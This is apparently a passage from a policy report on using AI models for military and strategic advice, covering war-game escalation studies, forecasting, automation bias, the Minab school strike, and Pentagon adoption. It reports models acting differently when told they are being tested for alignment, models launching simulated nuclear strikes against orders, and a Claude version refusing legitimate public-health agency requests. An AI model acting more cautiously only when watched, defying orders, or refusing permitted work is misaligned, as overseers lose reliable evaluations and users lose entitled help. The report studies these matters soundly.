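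Claude Opus 4.6 behaved differently from GPT-5.2. With English prompts, it launched in 90 per cent of runs when its side was losing but never when it was level or ahead. Language also affected some models' decisions. When comfortably ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. In a follow-up test, Touchent varied the language of the prompt and of the model's reasoning separately. With an English prompt, Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and in 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. When reasoning in Japanese, it often mentioned the moral consequences of a strike. Language had no such effect on five of the nine models, which launched in most runs in every language.

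Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked outright about using nuclear weapons. The launch rates therefore come from models that had been told they were playing a game. Leaders in a real crisis would presumably not describe it that way.

### What happens when a model knows it is being tested

Chupilkin (2026) found in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* that a single sentence can make models look much more cautious. (Alignment means how well an AI system's behaviour matches human goals and values.) Twenty models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, rated from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a full-scale war to make another government change its policy. Chupilkin set five factors to high or low: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. The models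 rated each of the 32 combinations ten times, then repeated the ratings with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start.

The models' average willingness to start a war fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model became less willing. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models, but when it was included, civilian victims had the largest influence on 12. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to winning and domestic support, rather than more to civilians. Relative to the spread of each model's answers, the weight of success fell by about a third, while the weight of civilian victims barely changed.

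So a model may give more cautious advice when a government openly tests it for safety than when officials later consult it. Chupilkin doesn't conclude that the models were deceiving anyone, and the experiment couldn't have shown that they were. People also answer differently when they know what an examiner wants to hear. Governments should test a model with the prompts their staff would use in a crisis.

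*The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025), an earlier paper by the same researcher, tested older models on scenarios that resembled recent wars. High domestic support and a high chance of victory each raised the main model's willingness to invade by more than 20 points, while each drawback lowered it by 10 or less. Average willingness ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude Sonnet 3.5, so two governments could get very different advice only because they had bought different models.

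Some changes in wording are relevant, though. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026), eight models played 3,604 games about American pressure on Denmark over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. Prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back close to its original level. This is a working paper and deserves less weight than the larger studies. A good adviser would also respond to evidence that an ally was about to use coercion. A government should worry when a model's answer shifts after a change that adds no information about the crisis, such as repeating the question or asking it in Japanese.

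### Making models less likely to escalate

Concern about escalation began with older models. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five of them run eight simulated nations for 14 days, with 27 actions to choose from. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly. The worst was GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained with human feedback, a method that rewards a model for the kinds of answers people prefer. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that changes to the scenario strongly affected their choices. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that in a later study of 12 models, some launched nuclear strikes against orders, and stronger reasoning did not prevent it.

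Some simple remedies seem to work. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated Rivera's simulation with Mistral 7B, a small model with little safety training. They first lowered the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, from 1 to almost zero. This cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. At the original temperature, telling the model to write private notes about ways to de-escalate before it acted cut the score by 57 per cent, and the model no longer took any nuclear actions. Giving the model a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8 per cent.

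These remedies cost nothing and need no technical skill, so Elbaum and Panter argue that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature. But they tested only one small model, and they didn't measure whether the simulated countries achieved their aims. A lower escalation score doesn't necessarily mean a better decision, because a country that gave up a vital interest at the first threat would also get a very low score.

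If a short instruction can make a model more peaceful, another can probably make it more aggressive. Evidence for this comes from the nuclear benchmark, where three models became more likely to choose nuclear options when given sentences about a threat to the state's survival. An official who already favours war could therefore get the advice he wanted without lying about the facts.

### Forecasting

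The best evidence for AI's judgement comes from forecasting contests, in which people and AI systems estimate the probability of future events. In spring 2025 professional forecasters were still clearly ahead. In summer 2026 the best AI systems nearly tied with them, and that September AI systems took the top two places in one contest, the Metaculus Cup.

These results deserve more weight than the war games as evidence of accuracy, because the forecasts are scored against real events and the models are compared with strong human forecasters. They also concern the kind of question leaders need answered. In March 1982, for example, a reliable estimate of the chance that Argentina would invade the Falklands within a month would have been very useful to the British cabinet. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that human judgement becomes more valuable as prediction gets easier, and that applies here because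 a government with a good forecast must still decide what it wants.

Suppose a perfect forecaster offered the cabinet two plans for recovering the islands. One has a 70 per cent chance of success and would lead to about 1,000 deaths, while the other has a 40 per cent chance and would lead to about 100. More forecasting would not help ministers choose, because the choice depends on how much the islands matter, whom the government is willing to put at risk and how it would cope with failure. If one plan also carried a small chance of a much wider war, ministers would have to decide how much of that risk to accept on everyone's behalf.

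The parts of a strategy also have to fit together. *AI as Strategist* (Gans, 2025) presents a mathematical model of this in an organisation. Each decision has a choice that would be best on its own, but the organisation also gains when its choices match one another, so the best choice in isolation can be wrong for the whole. San Carlos Water, for example, would have been a poor landing place, however good its beaches, if the navy couldn't have protected the ships there. People in the model can also reasonably disagree even when they have the same information, so a strategist has to win their agreement as well as be right. Gans assumes that AI is stronger where data are plentiful and people are stronger in new situations, so the model explains what a strategist has to do but isn't evidence of how well AI does it.

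Bargaining is harder to forecast than most events because the opponent is forecasting too. If a government is known to rely on a model that predicts its rival will give way at a certain point, the rival has a reason to hold out past that point. Payne's tournament also shows that a model can be accurate on average and still make the errors that matter most. Claude was the most accurate of the three models, missing by an average of 85 points on a 1,095-point ladder, but it failed to foresee GPT-5.2's sudden escalation at the deadline.

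Forecasting contests also can't test advice about options that leaders don't choose. A leader needs to know what would happen after a blockade, an invasion or an offer of talks, but only the chosen option produces a result. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, give this as one reason foreign policy advice is so hard to test. Governments also conceal their intentions and pursue several aims at once, so people disagree even about what counts as success. Pozniak and Sania screened nearly 80,000 research papers and found only 12 that directly addressed the evaluation of AI in foreign policy. They recommend breaking the work into smaller tasks and testing each one. For example, a tester could check whether a model had summarised a treaty correctly without knowing whether signing it was wise.

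### Simulated crises and human leaders

Simulations are good at exposing a model's weaknesses. If a model gives different answers when asked the same question twice, there is little reason to think it would be more consistent in a real crisis. Simulations are much worse at predicting how often a system in use would recommend a nuclear threat. Most of these tests make a model choose from a fixed menu, while a real adviser can answer follow-up questions, propose something new or say that the evidence is too thin. A government's system would also have its own instructions and documents, and Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each system separately.

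The tests seldom include people, so faults that people share can be mistaken for faults specific to the models. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of students who had the same briefings and options. The four simulations covered the Arctic, Taiwan, the Middle East and a wildfire in the United States. The models picked the same action as the students in 25 to 54 per cent of first-round decisions and in 16 to 33 per cent of second-round ones. Each decision had three to six options, so the second-round figures are about what random choice would produce.

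But the students, like the models, chose harsher measures in the second round. Solopova and colleagues measured the models' agreement with the students, not the quality of the decisions, so where a model disagreed, its choice may have been better. Students on a political science course, even well-briefed ones, are also a poor substitute for cabinet members.

Human leaders make many of the mistakes that Payne found in the models. GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate how aggressive its opponents would be and assumed that they reasoned as it did. Claude grew overconfident when it was ahead. Political scientists had documented such errors in statesmen long before language models existed, and in 1940 the Germans fooled the Allied generals about the main attack. No one can put the same crisis to a cabinet five times and erase its memory in between, so we don't know whether ministers would do better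 than the models' 43 per cent.

Human leaders have not used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, despite several crises in which the danger was real. Payne suggests that fear may have restrained them, and that models may lack anything equivalent. But he warns that 80 years is a short record and that luck may have played a part. People playing a war game don't face real missiles either, so the fairest test would put experienced officials and current models through the same simulation, with the same deadlines.

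Even if models and leaders were equally fallible, their errors would spread differently. A bad human adviser usually misleads one government. Pozniak and Sania point out that ministries and allied states may rely on models from the same few companies. One flaw could then mislead several governments in the same crisis, and each might take the others' agreement as confirmation.

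## Checking AI advice before acting on it

Leaders benefit from good advice only if they can tell that it is good. Checking advice means finding out whether an analysis or recommendation is sound before acting on it, which differs from verifying that another state is keeping a promise. AI has made many kinds of advice much faster to produce, but only some of them are fast to check.

A mathematical proof may take years to find, but it is easy to check. If someone writes it in a suitable formal language, a program can confirm every step, regardless of who or what found it. A flight plan is nearly as easy to check. Software may search thousands of routes for a bomber, but a navigator can test the one it picks with simple arithmetic. If the aircraft burns three tonnes of fuel an hour on a six-hour route, it needs 18 tonnes plus a reserve, so a plan that gives it 16 will fail.

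Strategic advice cannot be tested through repeated trials. Suppose a model advises a government to blockade a rival's port instead of opening talks. The situation happens only once, so nobody can count how often a blockade succeeds in it. The rival hides its limits, and if the talks never take place, there is no result to compare with the blockade's. The full results may also take years to appear, since a rival that backs down in the spring may spend the next decade rearming.

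Staff can still check some parts of the advice, as this invented example shows.

| Claim in the advice | How to check it | When the answer comes |
|---|---|---|
| The ships have enough fuel for a month | Arithmetic | Within minutes |
| The rival has two submarines in port | New satellite images or a second source | Within hours or days |
| The rival will give way within a month | Order the blockade and wait | After a month |
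| A blockade will work better than talks | No direct check exists | Never |

A staff could confirm the fuel and the submarines and still not know whether to recommend the blockade.

### How checking sets the pace

AI suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran campaign, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. As an illustration, one person reviewing 1,000 targets over 24 hours without a break would have 86 seconds for each, while fifty people working 12 hours each would have 36 minutes per target. Planners had prepared much of the list before the war, so many targets could have had a longer review.

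Suppose a proper check takes four hours, because someone has to compare old and new satellite images and trace where each report came from. Fifty reviewers could then clear 150 targets a day, whether the software suggested 1,000 or 5,000. To clear 1,000 in a day, the headquarters would need about 333 reviewers. Otherwise it would have to start a week earlier, strike fewer targets or shorten the check, and only a shorter check would let a commander strike all 1,000 tonight.

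Checking can also use up the time AI saves on a strategic decision. In the invented ten-day decision above, AI saved four and a half days. If staff need two days to check its work, the saving falls to two and a half. If they need four and a half, AI saves no time. Checking a campaign plan could plausibly take that long, because staff who receive a finished plan have to search for weak points, many of which they would have discovered while writing it themselves.

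### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran campaign, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026) has identified at least 157 people who died, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. A UN fact-finding mission gave the same figures, so early reports of more than 170 deaths were probably too high. According to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), the mission concluded that the United States had aimed at the school building itself and had not hit it by accident in an attack on the military site next door. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

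The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. It had once been inside the base's perimeter, but satellite images show that a wall went up between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis reported by Air Force Times. By 2026 the school had its own website.

People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that US military records still listed the Minab site as a Guard facility. They said Maven recommended attacking it, among other sites, on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much (summarised in EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026).

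The military missed several chances to catch the mistake. An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but no one acted on the note and the relevant computer systems did not share data, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited by The Decoder. The targeting platform contained warnings to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that officials ignored these warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Bloomberg also reported that specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site, and linked this to staff cuts.

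Somebody could have caught this mistake easily, perhaps by searching for the school's website or comparing old and new satellite images. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people and outdated information. Semafor adds that reviewers who didn't compare the images would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. This is compatible with Bloomberg's account, in which software passed on an outdated record and people accepted it. David Petraeus, a retired US general, also believes that a person made the final decision, but this is his own assessment.

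AI's exact part in the strike is still unknown. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data tools were to blame. It also reported that Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets, which is a smaller role than The Decoder describes. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* cites a Washington Post report that officials had added hundreds of locations to potential target lists in the weeks before the attack. It is unclear whether the school was one of them, how Maven ranked the site, how long anyone spent reviewing it, or whether planners using the same records without AI would have made the same mistake.

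The official inquiry has not answered these questions in public. CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported in July that leaders had held off on ordering a standard intelligence review, and AP (2026) reported the same month that the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 23 October. Until it does, most of what the public knows about the cause comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to protect themselves or their organisations.

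On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their concern that AI leaves people less time to intervene. The Minab case supports their warning that approval is no substitute for authenticating a target, which means confirming that the system has labelled it correctly. It is weaker evidence that AI left too little time, because the records had been wrong for years and the warnings were already in the system.

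### Experiments on automation bias

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested how readily 9,000 adults in nine countries accepted a machine's mistakes. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's military academy, in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

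The experiment worked as follows:

1. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practised on five pictures.
2. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft in a partly hidden picture.
3. An adviser suggested an answer. The researchers described it as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. Whether its suggestion was right was random.
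4. Participants kept their first answer or changed it.

Each person did ten of these rounds, some without the adviser. Kahn and colleagues based their main results on the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. When the AI was wrong, the civilians followed it about 18 per cent of the time and the cadets about 8 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. The cadets' military and AI training may explain the gap, though the experiment can't prove it. The researchers also surveyed the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was more familiar.

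Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of the easier rounds. This figure probably exaggerates their distrust, because the researchers counted anyone who didn't change their answer as rejecting the advice. Judging by the number of rounds in the calculation, that seems to include people who were already right and had no reason to change their answer when the AI agreed. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

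Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, against 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. Trusting a tested system more is sensible if the label is accurate, but in this experiment the "tested" adviser was no more likely to be right. A government that exaggerates how well it has tested a system could therefore make even trained officers trust it too much.

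In the original experiment, people with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly, while people with a little more tended to trust it too much. This excess trust levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore leave an official more confident in AI but no better at spotting its mistakes.

These error rates don't apply directly to cabinet decisions. Ministers have more than ten seconds, but they can't check a prediction about a rival by looking at a picture. Their task is closer to the harder rounds, in which the researchers completely hid one feature of the aircraft. Kahn and colleagues left those rounds out of their measure of automation bias because participants couldn't tell for certain whether the AI was right. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, when people fail to act because a system raises no alarm. A government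 that relied on AI to warn of an invasion could make this error even if no one accepted bad advice.

### Human approval at machine speed

Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College expect human approval to stop working in intense, AI-driven warfare. They compare the approving officers to two characters in the television comedy *I Love Lucy* who have to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, the women eat the ones they can't wrap or hide them in their clothes. Their supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster.

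Hill and Gerras argue that officers who can't slow the flow of decisions will find their own ways to clear the backlog. They might bundle decisions, for example by approving forty strikes as one "air-defence package" without knowing what each building is. They might approve whatever the AI recommends. Or they might change its settings without permission, so that it shows them less information or requires their approval less often. All three shortcuts would keep a person formally in charge while the AI made more of the decisions. A shortcut that helps one officer could also cause failures elsewhere, because the system's parts depend closely on one another.

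One user of Lavender, an Israeli system for selecting people to target in Gaza, described spending 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing but "a stamp of approval". Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the main fault was a policy that senior officers could have changed.

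People without AI also make terrible mistakes under pressure. In 1988 the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In this case, automation bias would have saved the passengers. The useful comparison is therefore between people with and without AI under the same pressure, which neither Minab nor the *Vincennes* provides.

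Hill and Gerras's argument fits targeting better than strategy, because no cabinet makes a thousand decisions about war in a day. But a leader who approves a campaign plan also approves hundreds of assumptions in it, most of which the leader will never read. The ministers who sent the Falklands task force relied on officers who had worked through their plan's assumptions and could answer questions about them. If a model writes the plan, some officers still need to know the plan well enough to answer those questions.

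### What a track record can show

Decision-makers can save checking time by relying on a model's record. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events it gives a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. If a calibrated model makes 100 such forecasts on unrelated questions, there is about a 95 per cent chance that between 61 and 79 of the events will happen. With only ten forecasts, that range is four to nine, so even a poor forecaster could easily look well calibrated.

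A government can build up hundreds of forecasts about troop movements, votes and sanctions in a few months, but it can't do the same for wars, and rare disasters are harder still. Suppose a model puts the risk of nuclear use in a certain kind of crisis at 1 per cent. If that is right, 20 such crises will all pass without nuclear use about 82 per cent of the time. If the true risk is 3 per cent, they will still do so about 54 per cent of the time. Twenty crises without nuclear use would therefore barely help leaders tell which figure was right.

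A record is more useful when leaders ask a model to forecast the early results of its own plan. Before a blockade, for instance, the model could estimate the chance that the rival will send warships within three days or ask a third country to mediate within a week. If these forecasts are badly wrong, the government can reconsider before committing too much to the plan. This takes very little effort, but it doesn't help with decisions that can't be reversed, such as a first strike.

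People can also become careless when a system has a good record. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. One remedy is to plant known mistakes among a system's recommendations during exercises and count how many the reviewers catch. A headquarters would then have a measured error rate for its reviewers as well as for its software. Airport security uses a similar method, inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray scans.

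### A second model and a second opinion

A second model could check the first one's work in minutes. Suppose the first model makes a serious mistake in 10 per cent of its plans. If the two models fail independently and the second misses 10 per cent of those mistakes, 1 per cent of all plans will contain a serious mistake that goes undetected. If the models tend to make the same errors and the second misses 60 per cent, the figure rises to 6 per cent. Even models from different companies may share errors because they were trained on much of the same text.

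At Minab, a second model that read the same outdated record would probably have approved the school as a target, but a much simpler program could have flagged the error by comparing the record with recent satellite images. Since the strike, Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. This should help if the AI uses new evidence and officers have to act on its warnings.

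An AI critic could also direct human attention to the doubtful cases. Suppose that ten of 1,000 targets are wrong, and that the critic flags nine of them but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the correct ones. Reviewers would then have about 59 flagged targets to examine. In the 600 hours it would take to spend 36 minutes on each of the 1,000 targets, they could spend about ten hours on each flagged one. One wrong target would still go unflagged, so staff would also need to check a random sample of the unflagged targets.

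Having the first model explain its advice is a less reliable check. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti found that the best designs get users to think critically about a system's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A model can write a fluent argument for a bad plan, and a tired minister may find that more convincing than a recommendation with no explanation.

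Organised dissent gives someone the job of arguing against a recommendation. It works best when the dissenters have their own access to the evidence and can delay a decision long enough for leaders to hear them. Israel's military intelligence created a devil's advocate unit after the surprise attack of 1973, but the unit did not prevent the one on 7 October 2023. Leaders can get used to objections from people whose job is to object. Dissenters who write their objections with the same AI model that made the recommendation may share its blind spots.

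AI could make it much faster to challenge a recommendation. Staff could ask one model for the best case for a blockade and another for the best case against it, then spend their time on the facts on which the two cases differ. This can expose some bad recommendations within an hour, though it can't show that a recommendation is right.

### Giving AI more authority in stages

A cautious government would widen an AI system's authority one task at a time. A model might first draft plans that officers check in full, then write routine parts that they only sample, and later act alone within tight limits. It would move to the next stage only after performing well on realistic cases compared with people doing the same job. According to 2024 figures repeated by Air Force Times, Maven's identifications were correct about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Newer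 versions may do much better, but a headquarters would need to test them to find out.

These tests would have to be part of normal work, partly because models can behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Each new version of a model would also need its own test record, and so would an old version given new instructions or data. If a company releases an update every two months and testing takes three, each version will be replaced before its testing is finished. The headquarters would then have to keep using the older version or automate much of the testing.

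Deciding how far to trust a model by its test record works well for refuelling schedules and maps, because staff can test it on thousands of cases with clear answers. A model that did well could write those parts of a campaign plan with little review, and staff could use the time saved to check the plan's assumptions about the enemy. Advice on whether to go to war can't be tested this way, because no government will face enough comparable wars. Leaders would still need people to review that advice in full, however well the model had done on everything else.

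## Why institutions slow down faster planning

The third premise is that the time AI saves is not lost when a plan that staff have checked goes through the rest of the institution. Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general, gave the classic reason for doubting this in *On War* (1832). He described a traveller who expects to cover the last two stages of a journey before dark, but finds no good horses at the next post station and bad roads beyond it, and arrives late at night, glad to find any bed. Clausewitz called the build-up of such small difficulties friction, and thought it distinguished real war from war on paper. Armies suffer badly from friction because they consist of individuals, any of whom can cause a delay.

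Institutional friction is everything inside an organisation, from reviews to poor data, that makes acting slower than planning on paper. A tool that writes plans faster does not by itself reduce this friction.

### How much time a faster tool can save

Suppose that a share *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before. The faster part now takes *p/s* of the original time, so the total falls by:

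*p*(1 − 1/*s*)

This is a form of Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to show how little it helps to add processors when part of a program can't use them.

Two figures from the planning trials can illustrate the limit but not measure it, because they come from different trials of different tasks. At Nellis, software was about 19 times faster than people, so *s* is 19. Thunderforge's reported saving was 36 per cent. If both figures applied to the same job, *p* would be about 38 per cent, because 0.38 × 18/19 = 0.36. In a ten-hour job, 3.8 hours of work would shrink to 12 minutes and the other 6.2 hours would stay the same. An instant tool would save only another 12 minutes, bringing the total saving to 38 per cent.

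Real offices depart from the formula in two ways. Steps can overlap, so a lawyer who reads a plan while planners are still writing it may add nothing to the total time. Faster planning can also create a queue. If a legal adviser can read four plans a day and planners who used to send three now send ten, 30 plans will be waiting after five days, and a new one will wait another seven and a half working days. The staff would get its plans approved later than before it had AI. It could avoid the queue by sending only its three best plans each day, but it would give up most of the extra output.

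### Friction that wastes time and friction that protects

Some institutional delays only waste time, as when a clerk retypes a list because two computer systems use incompatible formats. Others come from safeguards. A legal review can stop an unlawful strike, a second signature guards against one officer's error or malice, and a dissenting adviser may expose a false assumption. A sensible government would remove only the wasteful delays, but many procedures both waste time and provide protection.

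Requiring a second officer to sign a plan protects people if both officers read it, but only adds an hour if the second officer signs whatever the first has signed. The written rule is the same in both cases, so a reformer has to find out what the officers actually do.

Software raises a similar problem. Before a program can run on a US military network, it needs a security approval called an authorisation to operate. This process can keep out a program that would leak secrets, but one command may spend months repeating an approval that another has already given. Commands can avoid the repetition and still keep the check by accepting each other's approvals, as long as their networks are similar enough that a program approved as secure on one would also be secure on the other.

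Secrecy rules are harder to judge because limiting who can see a file protects agents and intercepted signals but also keeps useful facts from the people who need them. Seemingly minor friction may have contributed to deaths at Minab, where the relevant computer systems reportedly didn't share data. Rivalry between armed services can waste days as each defends its own plans, but it also gives each a motive to find flaws in the other's.

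One way to tell whether a step protects against mistakes or wastes time is to count how often it changes the result. If lawyers altered 40 of the last 200 plans, their review is having an effect. If they altered none, the review may still be worth keeping, because the errors it guards against may be rare. There is about a 67 per cent chance that 200 plans would contain no disastrous error that only the lawyers would catch, if one plan in 500 contains such an error. Planners may also take more care because they know a lawyer will read their plans, and the count would miss that effect.

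### The case that strategic decisions will stay slow

Goldfarb and Lindsay give the main theoretical reason to expect friction to last. According to Georgia Tech, Lindsay's university, they divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. For a blockade, the data would include where the rival's ships are, and the prediction would be whether the rival will give way. Judgement means deciding whether that result is worth the risk, and action means sending ships. In the formula, prediction belongs to *p*, and much of the rest belongs to the share that stays slow.

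They also expect AI to create friction. Armed forces that adopt it will tend to become more complex, because they need people to supply good data and exercise judgement across many tasks. Rivals will have more reason to attack both the data and the judgement. If an enemy plants false reports in a planning system's data, for example, staff will have to recheck reports they would otherwise have trusted.

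The article appeared before ChatGPT, and its point about data is weaker now. Language models can read untidy reports, translate them and reconcile different formats, which older prediction systems did badly. Its point about judgement remains more relevant, because ministers still have to decide how much an island or an alliance is worth.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. Kapoor and Narayanan had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that adoption in safety-critical fields lags decades behind invention.

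The US military does not fit that earlier claim neatly. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and Central Command was using it in a war by the end of February 2026. But a headquarters can start using a model long before it changes how it makes decisions, and Kapoor and colleagues think this organisational change is the slow part.

They also think bottlenecks can change. In medicine, for example, AI may discover drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. They write that many people stop there but should go on to ask whether trials could become faster too. The same question applies to the slow steps in a military headquarters.

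### Rebuilding the headquarters around AI

Besides adding AI to its existing procedures, an institution can employ fewer people, remove steps and redesign the work. In the ten-hour example, better software alone could not bring the job below the 6.2 hours that AI left untouched, but halving those hours would bring the whole job down to 3.3 hours.

Richards and Arrington propose shrinking the part of a headquarters that produces information and largely keeping the part that coordinates it and takes responsibility for it. They suggest starting with the running estimate, the assessment that each staff section keeps up to date for the commander. AI could do much of the information gathering and revising, leaving a smaller group of more experienced officers to interpret the result.

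A smaller staff would also spend less time consulting each other. Thirty people form 435 pairs who might need to talk, while ten form only 45. Richards and Arrington add that small headquarters are easier to disperse and emit fewer signals for an enemy to detect.

But spare people also provide protection. If a network link fails or a section chief is lost during a crisis, a small staff may have nobody to take over. It might also have cut the officers who knew the plan well enough to question it. Richards and Arrington want the Pentagon to try the idea at one headquarters first. Until someone does, any estimate of the saving is a guess.

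Rivalry gives governments a reason to attempt such changes before they have good evidence for them. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) argues that strategic competition presses US forces to adopt AI faster and can make institutions less tolerant of deep evaluation and debate. Competition can therefore remove sources of delay, but institutions may cut useful review before wasteful procedure.

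### The Pentagon's adoption drive

The Pentagon has spent 2026 trying to remove institutional obstacles, so its record shows how fast a large institution can change. Most of the obstacles it has targeted delay the adoption of AI, rather than decisions made with AI. Slow adoption still affects planning, because a headquarters can't plan faster with software it isn't allowed to run.

In his 9 January strategy for the Department of War, Hegseth said he wanted the latest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a main criterion for buying them. He also created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He set it up to remove what he called "blockers", including those in data sharing, security approvals, testing, certification, contracting and hiring.

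Parts of the strategy target waste fairly precisely. Hegseth called for commands to accept each other's security approvals quickly, and gave offices that refuse a request for data seven days to justify the refusal, so an office with a good reason for secrecy can still say no. But he also listed testing alongside paperwork as a barrier. He wrote in the strategy that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that he said in a speech that month that the department would treat barriers, including testing, as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

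The Pentagon's AI acceleration strategy was its third AI strategy in about four years, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026), citing Defense One. The need for a third suggests that the first two did not remove the institutional friction.

President Trump followed in June with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He told national security agencies to adopt the most advanced models "without delay" and remove unnecessary barriers, but also to make sure their AI is reliable and controllable. Officials had 120 days, until early October, to write a joint strategy for managing the risks and to submit standard methods for testing AI.

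Kane and Chaudhry see the memorandum as another case of adopting AI before building the necessary systems. They say it requires agencies to deploy new models within a month and names no office responsible for assurance. The memorandum's public text supports neither criticism. The 30-day target comes from Hegseth's January strategy, and the memorandum assigns assurance and testing to named officials, including the director of national intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency. They are right, though, that it directs no money to this work. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes the memorandum as a turn towards caution, partly because it bans unlawful surveillance, which the administration's earlier directives did not.

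The dates partly support each reading. Trump did order common test methods, but they were due almost nine months after Hegseth had set the 30-day target. The Pentagon and its cloud providers were already testing each new version of Claude before approving it, so the military wasn't fielding untested models. But the number of models to test was about to grow, because on 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of AI companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight. If each released a major model every three months, testers would have two or three to test each month. Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon has not expanded its testing facilities, workforce or legal staff to match.

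Hegseth had also promised users first demonstrations of seven priority projects within six months, or by early July. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed this deadline and said nothing about the projects' status. The failure may have been partial, since Richards and Arrington report that one of the projects, Agent Network, which produces options for commanders, launched in June. Even so, Hegseth apparently couldn't get all seven projects to a first demonstration on time, despite having declared a "wartime approach" to delay.

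### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

Suppliers can also create friction. Anthropic's contracts for military use of Claude had always ruled out two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

The government argues that elected leaders and the officials who answer to them should decide how to fight within the law. It also fears delay. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, told a court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. In a crisis, a commander might not have time for such a call. The government also cites a 2025 incident in which a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers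 for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, before Anthropic and its partners worked on a fix. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argues that a company may decline the government's business but can't become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

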